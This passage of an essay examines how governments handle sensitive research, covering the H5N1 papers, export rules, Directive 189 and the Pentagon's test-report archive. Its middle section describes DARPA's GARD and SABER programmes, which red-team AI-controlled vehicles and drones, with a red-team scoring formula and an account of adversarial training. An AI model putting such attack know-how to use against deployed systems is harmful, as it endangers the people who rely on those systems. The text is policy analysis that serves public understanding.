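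The journals did not commit themselves. The science journalist Carl Zimmer, in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, summarised their answer as asking how responsible scientists would get the data. He quoted the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who opposed the cuts because scientific papers are meant to let others repeat the work. Racaniello added that nobody could conclude from the ferret studies how the virus would behave in people. His objection to the cuts applies even if every specialist gets the full text, because critics outside the approved group could not check the result.

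### Who needed the details

Supporters of publishing the details argued on public health grounds that health officials given only the conclusion would know to worry but not what to look for. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 is common collect samples from birds and sick people. If they know which genetic changes matter, they can judge which samples are the most worrying, and governments can make better decisions about which strains to use for vaccines and how much vaccine to stockpile.

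People who favoured removing the details answered that few readers could use them in this way. A flu laboratory or vaccine maker might need the full text, but most subscribers to *Science* did not. The board's chair said the aim had never been to keep information from people with a legitimate need. This argument works only if somebody can get the full text to the people who need it.

Some board members later doubted that the details would soon help even the specialists much. They argued that the virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so looking for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. They also thought that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. If they were right, withholding the details for a few years would have done little harm.

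The benefits are still in dispute. *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, argues that such work could never have predicted the next pandemic, and notes that a coronavirus caused it. That is a fair reply to anyone who promised predictions, but it is weaker evidence about flu surveillance, because a coronavirus pandemic does not test whether laboratories got better at assessing flu samples.

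### Why there was no system for vetted readers

The government had no ready legal way to give the details to only a few hundred people around the world. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2006) explained to Congress that federal policy, dating from the 1985 White House directive, was to use classification when the government wanted to limit who saw the results of fundamental research. Classification suited this case badly because health officials in Asia and Fouchier's own team had no American security clearance. It was also doubtful that the US government controlled a Dutch hospital's results just because it had helped pay for them. The government did not issue its regulation on controlled unclassified information, the category between secret and public, until 2016.

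Export law probably made it harder to publish a paper without its sensitive details and share those details privately. A passage withheld from the public might no longer qualify for the American exemption for fundamental research, so a scientist might need a licence to email it to a foreign flu laboratory. The people with the best reason to read the details often worked abroad, in countries where the virus was circulating.

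There were also practical problems. Somebody had to decide who counted as a legitimate reader, whether to trust laboratories in countries that had poor relations with the United States, and what would happen to a reader who passed the text to a colleague. An AI company can switch off a vetted customer's access to a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can take back the details of a paper from a virologist who has read it.

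An example with made-up numbers shows why the lack of a middle option matters. Suppose the details are worth 10 to public health if everyone can read them, 8 if only vetted readers can, and 0 if the government classifies them. The harm from misuse depends on how many people see the details.

| Choice | Total if officials think misuse is less likely | Total if officials think misuse is more likely |
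|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Give details to vetted readers | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Classify | 0 | 0 |

Vetted access is the best choice in both columns. But if the law offers only publication and classification, officials publish everything in one case and classify everything in the other. One alarming briefing can therefore move them from full publication to full classification, although a much milder change would have been enough.

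The authors and journals could still have agreed to publish the conclusions and withhold the details from everyone. But then flu laboratories would not have received the details, and every capable virologist would have learned that the result was achievable.

### The reversal of March 2012

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting on the two studies. The authors presented unpublished data, clarified their findings and then revised their papers. NSABB met again in private on 29 and 30 March and heard from the authors, flu experts, journal editors and security officials. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

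The majority no longer thought the papers gave anyone enough information for misuse in the near future. In their reading, neither revised paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They had also seen new evidence from the field suggesting that the details could help surveillance. And they feared other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information, which could damage the cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

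The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did describe a virus that spread between ferrets and seemed as dangerous as the original, and that the information could soon enable misuse. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his group had worked with less virulent strains. Experts given the same manuscripts and briefings therefore disagreed about a basic fact as well as about how much risk to accept.

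The majority did not support publishing everything, and said Fouchier should not add information that would let someone make a virus with both dangerous properties. They also asked the government to set up controlled access quickly, because they expected later findings that only some researchers and officials should see. The dissenters agreed that controlled access was a critical need.

The board said it reversed its advice because of the new data and the clarifications. It did not cite the lack of a system for giving vetted readers the details, but that lack probably still influenced the outcome, because by March the choice was mostly between publishing the details for everyone and keeping them from the people who might use them well. Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April.

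### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier could not yet publish because the Dutch government said he needed an export licence. According to slides posted online by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the American debate surprised Dutch officials, who saw the licence as the only tool they had. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the requirement covered applied but not fundamental life science research. Dutch officials therefore treated the study as applied research, while American officials had handled it as unclassified science and were about to clear it for publication.

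*Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service, reported that Fouchier at first said he would send the revised paper to *Science* without a licence, which carried a penalty of up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. *Science* published the paper in June. An earlier version had been in the United States since the previous year, so a refusal would have come too late to keep the research in the Netherlands.

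Erasmus went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, which meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, holding that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence. As in the *Progressive* and *Bernstein* cases, the work was published and the courts left the main legal question open.

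### From controlling papers to controlling funding

The day before the board reversed its advice, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to review the risks of federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The board welcomed the policy because a funder can change or stop a project at the start much more easily than an editor can deal with a finished manuscript. In March 2013, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* gave Congress stronger options, including compulsory government review before publication and federal licences for researchers who do such experiments or read the results. The report warned that these measures might reduce the number and quality of studies.

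American policy has since concentrated on funding. In 2024 the government replaced several earlier policies with a single one that still let agencies fund risky work after a review. President Trump ordered a stricter policy in May 2025. The following month NIH said it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for such research elsewhere, according to the notice quoted by the University of Maine. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties.

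The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project only might have such a result, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists must assess their own proposals and sign a statement about the result of the assessment. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

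The policy's requirements for publication are much weaker. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any limits the funder placed on information. Journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing such papers but are not required to. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, says the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. The policy does not create the controlled access to sensitive findings that the board asked for fourteen years earlier.

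A funding ban avoids the problem of 2011 by trying to ensure that there are no dangerous details to withhold, but it also prevents any useful warnings the banned experiments would have produced. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the new US policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, and welcomes this. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

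The policy also leaves gaps. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report such work every year. According to the policy, only a new law could stop all of it. As of early October 2026, the review body's deadline had not yet passed. In one passage the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance, and in another it gives them 180. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place.

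Research done entirely on computers remains allowed, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ban applies once a scientist proposes to make a dangerous agent that a computer has designed. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor work that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with a ban on funding biological research that uses AI.

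The policy sets no levels of access to the biological data that developers use to train AI models, so decisions about unclassified data rest largely with the people who hold or use it. For example, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants when it trained Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025.

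## Defence-funded university research and the fundamental research rule

The lack of a middle option in the bird flu dispute goes back to a policy that President Reagan signed in 1985. It followed several years of argument about Soviet spying, when some officials wanted more control over what American scientists published and told foreigners. The dispute over cryptography papers was part of that argument.

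### The Corson report

The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of the problem by a National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a substantial amount of American technology, much of it directly relevant to weapons, and that some Soviet exchange visitors had intelligence assignments. But it saw a strong consensus that "very little" of the leakage came from universities and open scientific communication. It also doubted that what the Soviet military learned this way would help it much in the near term.

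The panel was more worried about the "know-how" people gain from working on a project for a long time. A visitor who spends a year making circuits in an American laboratory learns techniques that don't appear in articles. The panel also warned that the finding might not last, because campuses would become better places to steal technology if university scientists moved further into military applications.

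The panel wanted most university research to be completely open, whether basic or applied. It thought the government should consider classifying research that would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time. Between the two it left a small "gray area" for research on a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- the technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short;
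- it has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual use and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For this grey area, the panel accepted two kinds of restriction, which the government and the university would write into an agreement. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from taking part in the project. It could also receive manuscripts at the same time as the publisher and would have 60 days to ask for changes, but it could not order any. The panel did not want officials to use export rules for this purpose.

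The panel opposed wider controls partly for practical reasons. It argued that secrecy would not last, because the Soviet Union had many other ways to get the same information, and that controls would slow down American researchers and the companies that used their results. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", and Kantrowitz later made a similar argument about long rivalries.

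### Directive 189

Under Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, the results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive requires agencies to decide whether to classify a project before awarding the money, and to review their grants and contracts periodically. Agencies may not put any other restriction on unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

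The directive left out the Corson panel's grey area, in which an agency could have asked for 60 days to read a paper on a sensitive production technique. Under the directive, an agency must either classify the work or leave it unrestricted, unless a statute gives it another power. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) cites Harold Relyea, who wrote a book on such controls, for the view that the directive "imperfectly reflected" the panel's advice.

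The directive gives no reason for choosing classification, but the choice has clear advantages for universities. An official needs legal authority to classify something and has to follow written rules, whereas a contract officer can call a topic "sensitive" without either. The decision also comes early, so a university that refuses secret work can turn down the money before any student has started a thesis on the subject. Officials also have some reason to use classification rarely, because the agency has to pay for clearances and secure rooms and loses most of the researchers it might have hired.

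The exception for statutes allows restrictions under export law, the Atomic Energy Act and patent secrecy orders. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the directive and the memorandum that accompanied it. The directive does not cover privately funded research. Its definition also depends on what scientists ordinarily publish. If most leading AI companies stopped publishing their methods, an official could argue that such work no longer fits the definition, although academics would presumably still publish theirs.

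Scientists welcomed the directive anyway. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in the November 1985 issue of *Physics Today*, called it a milestone but added that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating." After the September 2001 attacks, researchers complained that the Pentagon was restricting more of the unclassified research it funded. In June 2008 John Young, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, ordered its agencies to stop imposing such restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*. His successor, Ashton Carter, repeated the order in nearly the same words in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists could not tell why Carter thought a second order necessary, though agencies may not have followed the first one everywhere.

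### How the export rules apply the line

A presidential directive cannot exempt anyone from a statute, so scientists rely mainly on two exclusions in the regulations for protection from export law.

The civilian export rules do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything that anyone can get from a public website, a library or an open conference, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. They also exclude fundamental research, which protects scientists in the months before publication. Without this second exclusion, a professor might need a licence to discuss a finding with a Chinese doctoral student in May, even if the professor could publish it without one in June.

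According to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), researchers covered by the second exclusion can generally work even with citizens of countries the US government distrusts. But they lose the exclusion as soon as they give a sponsor the right to refuse publication, even if the subject is harmless and the sponsor never uses that right.

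A laboratory that loses the exclusion may need a licence. Mayer Brown explains that this depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and how the recipient will use the technology. Someone has to check these details for every foreign member of the group.

The separate rules on arms exports have a narrower exclusion for research at accredited American universities. COGR (2001), an association of research universities, summarised the directive as excluding university-based fundamental research from export controls altogether. This overstates the directive, which makes an exception for statutes, and export controls rest on statutes. The Commerce and State Departments could therefore narrow the exclusions by changing their regulations, without any change to the directive.

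### An open campus and a closed laboratory

The National Academies panel noted in 1982 that most universities would not do classified work, and that some did it only in off-campus facilities. MIT, the best-known example, keeps classified research off its Cambridge campus and does it at Lincoln Laboratory, which it runs for the Defense Department in Lexington, Massachusetts. The laboratory opened in 1951 to design air defences. After student protests in 1969, MIT gave up another laboratory, which designed missile guidance systems, but kept Lincoln. In 2002 a faculty committee recommended that classified work stay off campus and that no student should need a security clearance to write a thesis.

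This arrangement separates open and secret research by location, which is easier than deciding which ideas to restrict. Foreign students can attend any seminar on campus, and professors can work on secret projects at Lincoln Laboratory in Lexington. The arrangement works best when a whole project is either open or secret. An unclassified contract may still give the sponsor a right to approve publication, so a university that wants an open campus has to refuse such contracts as well as classified ones. Researchers at the two sites can still work together, and since 2019 they have collaborated with Air Force personnel on unclassified AI projects.

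### What GARD and SABER researchers may publish

DARPA treats one of its two programmes on deceiving AI systems as fundamental research and the other as restricted, for reasons given in their founding documents. Both documents apply nearly the same test. DARPA restricts publication if the research is highly likely to reveal "performance characteristics of military systems" or manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defence.

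In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA expected that researchers could meet the programme's goals through fundamental research. It did not plan to restrict publication of such work, and it required papers. Teams working on theory had to produce general results for other researchers, and the team building the test platform had to make it usable by other organisations. Foreign organisations could take part if they followed export and security laws. The released items include a set of "test dummies", sample defences that represent common approaches, according to *GARD*.

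GARD also made openness less risky by limiting researchers to published attacks and excluding the invention of new ones. A library of known attacks saves an attacker some effort but reveals little that is new. Bruce Draper, who later managed the programme, cited cryptographers' finding that technology improves "if you are open to letting people take a run at things", MeriTalk reported.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) calls for new attack techniques and a toolkit that combines them. DARPA required approval before publication because it expected either that fundamental research could not meet the goals or that the work would probably reveal how military systems perform. The call excludes foreign organisations and individuals.

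The programme's measurements show why DARPA expected this. The plan has two exercises, one with ground vehicles and one with drones, and each consists of four week-long experiments over nine months. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a vehicle that is driving itself to a destination. DARPA calculates a score for the red team:

score = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

Here *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that DARPA sets for each exercise. If an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 kilometres an hour to 12, *P* is 0.6. With *T* and *C* both at 0.3 and each weight at one third, the score is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40 per cent between the first experiment and the last. Publishing *P* would reveal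 how badly an attack can impair that vehicle, so the main result is a performance characteristic of a military system.

SABER is also further from safety research than its name suggests. When an applicant asked whether it covered defending against attacks, DARPA answered that it was interested only in assessing vulnerabilities. The red team will report its findings to the people who run the vehicles and drones, but the programme does not include making those systems more robust. Ways of attacking an enemy's AI-controlled drones are "certainly within scope", and US Cyber Command is among the intended users of the results.

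The two programmes also treat university subcontractors differently. Under GARD, a university could do fundamental research as a subcontractor even if the main contractor's work was restricted, as long as the contractor explained why. SABER makes no such exception, so a university that refuses approval clauses on principle cannot join, even for the unclassified parts. Federally funded research centres such as Lincoln can take part another way, because DARPA allowed for them on the government's own team.

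### One training method on two kinds of data

Adversarial training is a common defence for image classifiers, and DARPA described it in 2019 as promising. For each training picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the computer looks for the small change *d* that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible. It then adjusts the model's weights *w* to reduce this worst error:

minimise over *w* the average of [ max over *d* of *L*(*w*, *x* + *d*, *y*) ], where no pixel changes by more than *e*

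If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and *e* is 8, the model learns to ignore changes too faint for most people to notice. This doesn't guarantee protection against a white sticker on a black surface, which changes some pixels by 255. The search also makes training slow, because the computer has to attack its own model repeatedly.

A university team with one foreign student might want to speed up this method. It could test the idea on public photographs and later on recordings from a particular fighter aircraft's radar.

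| What the team does | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Signs a contract for fundamental research with no limits on publication or participation | Directive 189, because the agency has chosen not to classify the project, and the fundamental research exclusion |
| Trains the model on public photographs | Nothing new, and the foreign student can work on everything |
| Puts the paper and code on a public website | The exclusion for published information |
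| Signs a second contract that lets the Air Force refuse publication | Export rules for the results of the second project, because the fundamental research exclusion does not cover them |
| Receives the radar recordings | Controls on the recordings themselves, probably under the arms export rules, and possibly as CUI or classified information |
| Measures how often the trained model misreads the radar | Possible classification, because the figure describes a weakness in a military system |

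The original paper stays public. The restrictions begin when the team signs the second contract, before it has learned anything sensitive. If the team finds a way to halve the training time for any kind of data while working on the radar, it still needs the Air Force's permission to publish the result, even though the result contains nothing about the aircraft.

The team could avoid the problem by testing its idea on public radar data first. One example is MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that DARPA and the Air Force released in the 1990s and that researchers still use.

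DARPA planned that if a GARD project moved away from fundamental research, its contract terms for protecting sensitive defence information would begin to apply to the new work. But somebody has to notice the change, and researchers who gradually replace public data with military data may not notice it.

### Does AI move too fast for this line?

The distinction between fundamental research and weapons development made sense when years of engineering separated a physics paper from a radar. In AI, a team can sometimes download a published method, retrain a model on its own pictures and have a useful system within weeks. Critics can argue that a paper on robust vision is therefore practically a weapon component, and that it is a mistake to leave it open because it counts as research. The Corson panel's first condition for the grey area, a short time from science to application, describes AI well.

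But the panel required all four conditions, and AI methods usually do not meet the last one because the United States is not their only source. Laboratories in China and elsewhere publish similar work. An American restriction on these methods would mostly keep them from Americans and their allies.

Léveillé (2019), in *Embrace Open-Source Military Research to Win the AI Competition*, accepted that very similar algorithms work well in very different fields and concluded that the Pentagon should publish more of its own. He had worked on AI for military programmes for nearly ten years and thought that restrictions on outside collaboration had held the research back. He noted that the best teams in public contests tend to finish close together. In the 2017 ImageNet contest, 29 of 38 entries classified objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In a contest to fool an image classifier, the top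 five of 91 entries scored between 75 and 78 per cent. A rival gains little from seeing a secret team's algorithm if that team would do only slightly better than the public ones. He wanted the Pentagon to hide an algorithm's intended use, and thought it could even release some military datasets, perhaps slightly altered.

His evidence is fairly weak on the most important point. Teams that compete in public may finish close together because they read the same papers, so we can infer little from their results about a secret team with better data or much more computing power. The figures also come from image recognition contests in the 2010s, which small teams could afford to enter. The most capable models now cost far more to train, so a method from one of the few companies that build them might help a rival more.

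His argument about the work that comes after the algorithm is stronger. A model that recognises targets well can become much less accurate with a different camera or computer. DARPA gave similar reasons for starting SABER. Most published attacks are designed for an attacker who controls the model's input exactly and can see its weights. On a battlefield the light changes, both the vehicle and the target move, and the attacker first has to get access to the system. DARPA did not know how well the attacks would work there. This suggests that adapting a method to a military system takes substantial work, but it may also mean that few people had tried.

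Even if fitting a public method to a military system became much quicker, a government could still treat the method and the application differently. But secrecy about the application would be useful for less time. If a rival needs two years to fit a public method to its own radar, hiding the American version may protect a two-year lead. If the rival needs only two weeks, hiding it achieves little, and officials will be tempted to restrict the method instead, which would mean classifying research that foreign laboratories can do themselves.

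### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The directive was still in force in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and the civilian export rules still excluded fundamental research. The rule on controlled information that the government proposed in June also relies on the directive. Recent restrictions have mostly concerned the people and institutions that American researchers work with.

In the defence budget law for 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that universities do with certain foreign institutions, and it extended the bar to 2026. The Pentagon can grant waivers. Its list of barred partners has 130 institutions, most in China and the rest in Russia and Iran, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). The Pentagon added prominent civilian universities to the list in July 2026. The bar fits within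 the directive's exception because it is a statute.

On 17 August the Pentagon ordered the audits of foreign partnerships that Peck later reported on, and gave the universities until the end of the month. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In October the Pentagon counted more than 80 "termination-related actions" at the 30 universities, in a statement that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted in *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some universities had, as a precaution, ended relationships with institutions not on the list.

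Congress has considered going further. A September 2025 bill would apply the funding bar to all federal agencies. Another proposal, which Congress did not pass, would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for foreign institutions of concern.

These measures address the Corson panel's main worry, which was the know-how that people gain by working together. The panel would have limited participation only in research on technologies that met its four conditions, whereas the funding bar depends on the partner and applies to any subject. The bar does not stop anyone from publishing. An American professor with Pentagon funding can still post a paper on robust image classifiers where a researcher at a listed Chinese university can read it, but the Pentagon needs a waiver to fund a project on which the two collaborate.

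## Safety failures and test reports of military systems

Accidents can reveal the kind of weakness that SABER's red team looks for in military systems. A report on why a weapon failed helps its crews, allied pilots and the engineers of similar machines, but it may also show an enemy how to make the weapon fail again. After an American air defence system killed three friendly airmen in 2003, officials published the main lessons and kept the technical details secret. In 2026 the Pentagon closed a public archive of weapons test reports that had never contained classified information.

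### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and flight path. One class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and could destroy the Patriot battery. The crew can set the computer to fire only with their approval or to fire automatically. The automatic mode is there because some missiles arrive before people have time to think.

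On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile. The battery sent an automatic radio query, which friendly aircraft answer with a code, but the Tornado did not respond, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both men on the Tornado. Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments indicated that a radar had locked on to his aircraft fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

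Unlike in Kuwait, where the crew chose to fire, it seems that nobody chose to fire at the F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, which limited its contact with headquarters. The crew's training concentrated on recognising threats and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

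False alarms can make up a large share of all alarms even when the computer is almost always right. Suppose that Patriot radars observe friendly aircraft two million times during a war, and that the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 500,000 observations. It would raise four false alarms. If the enemy fires nine missiles, 4 of the 13 alarms are false, or nearly a third. The error rate is made up, but nine is the number of Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged in 2003. A crew that trains mostly on simulated attacks, where nearly every alarm is real, will learn to trust the computer more than it should when many friendly aircraft are flying.

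### What the Defense Science Board made public

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance in the war. It published a short summary in January 2005, while the full report stayed classified. The board judged Patriot a success against ballistic missiles but described three weaknesses. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot batteries did not share enough information with other air defence units. The system was also largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack better than a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

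The summary left out how the software distinguishes an aircraft from a missile and at what values it goes wrong. Similarly, when the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004, it said the criteria were too broad but did not print them.

The published part was enough for research on how people supervise machines. The Army asked John Hawley, a psychologist at its research laboratory who had worked on Patriot years before, to study the human side of the shootdowns. In publications from 2005 onwards, he and his colleagues argued that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that the Army had made this worse by putting inexperienced soldiers at the controls and drilling them in routines. In a 2017 report for a Washington think tank, Hawley warned that a human supervisor without real expertise gives little protection. Researchers who study autonomous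 weapons now often cite the Patriot cases as evidence that a human with the power to intervene may not do so.

Outside researchers still can't check how much of the blame belongs to the software rather than the crews, because the data they would need is classified. This matters more for judging whether the Army has fixed Patriot than for drawing a general lesson about human attention, which psychologists can test on other machines.

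### The weapons testing office

Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing, known as DOT&E, in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions and reports to Congress every year. Its public reports mostly describe problems in general terms. In one recent report, the office wrote that a new radar jammer for Navy aircraft was still unreliable, now because of its software, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related*. The office added that it could not yet draw definitive conclusions about how well the jammer would work.

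In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the office's staff by about 74 per cent and its budget by almost 80 per cent. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian positions before the cuts and 30 afterwards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists positions that add up to 45 by January 2026, so the office has regained some. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now had to cover kinds of warfare they had no expertise in, and for about two months they could not use the central store of test data, which a contractor managed.

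The office still produced a report for 2025, which reached Congress on 13 March 2026, about six weeks after the legal deadline. On 30 July the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of annual reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues only after an FBI background check.

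The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found on 17 August that the office had taken down the links but left many of the files at their old addresses. POGO collected these files in its own archive. Foreign intelligence services had also had up to 25 years to download the old reports. Closing the office's archive therefore does little to keep its contents from a capable adversary, though withholding future reports could keep their contents secret.

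### Whether the Pentagon has to publish

Two sections of American law apply. Under the first, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, if the director sends Congress a classified or controlled version of the report, the director must also send an unclassified one that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". Congress adopted that wording in 2022, after a similar dispute. The office had put information about failures of the F-35 fighter and other weapons into a controlled edition for Congress. It returned to a single public report the next year, Inside Defense reported.

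That section gives Congress a right to a clean version but does not mention the public. The second section, part of the U.S. Code, requires the Pentagon to post its legally required reports to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable". This duty dates from a December 2013 amendment and covers only later reports, so it does not protect the older half of the archive.

POGO's Greg Williams called the legal language "extraordinarily plain", and to his group the removal appears to break the law. But one of the second section's exceptions covers any information that the Secretary of Defense decides to withhold in the interest of national security, and Hegseth could try to use it. The Pentagon's public explanation does not mention such a decision. The exception would also be hard to reconcile with the first section, because the Pentagon would have to argue that a report that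 needs no dissemination controls when it goes to Congress needs them when it goes to the public.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross made the main objections in a letter to Hegseth on 12 August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They accepted that some findings must be classified but argued that Congress had always intended the public to have an unclassified report, partly so that the Pentagon would fix faults before those faults killed soldiers. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. Warren pointed out that Henninger had promised at her nomination hearing to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

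Some critics suspect that the Pentagon has another motive for the cuts. A 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that they were retaliation for the testing office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The public evidence does not settle whether this is true. Warren also protested to Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, about the earlier restrictions, so her objection isn't simply partisan.

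Army Times reported at the end of August that readers still needed the card, and the Pentagon has shown no public sign since of restoring access. Congress cannot easily force it to. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains that when the executive ignores a statute, Congress has to rely on its control of spending, on oversight and ultimately on impeachment. Forcing the Pentagon to act may become easier in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and most of the senior Democrats on the armed services subcommittees, including Warren and Norcross, are now in line to chair them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

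### Assembling secrets from harmless documents

The Pentagon's reasoning, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, is that facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. This is sometimes true, as Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb showed. American courts have accepted the theory for decades, and in 1985 the Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers it had paid.

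Combining documents reveals the most when they describe different aspects of the same thing. Suppose an enemy learns from a test report that a ship's radar often breaks down in hot weather, from a budget document that the new cooling parts will arrive in 2028, and from a press release which ships will spend next summer in the Persian Gulf. Each fact alone is of little use to the enemy, but together they suggest where and when an attack on a ship would be most likely to succeed.

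AI makes such combinations easier to find. A thousand documents contain 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. No team of analysts can compare them all, but a language model can read every document and look for those that mention the same part or ship. Large powers already pay people to look for these connections, so the gain is probably greater for small states and armed groups. AI cannot supply a fact that appears in no document, and it may draw false connections, so somebody has to check its results.

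The case for withholding a document depends on how much it adds to everything else an enemy can read, so AI does not necessarily strengthen that case for a given document. Let *h* be the harm if an enemy works out a weakness, *p* the chance of this when the document is public, and *q* the chance when it is not. The expected harm of publishing the document is then *h*(*p* − *q*).

| Made-up case, with *h* = 100 | *p* | *q* | Expected harm from publishing |
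|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2 |
| With AI, when other sources contain most of the same facts | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1 |
| With AI, when the document contains facts found nowhere else | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20 |

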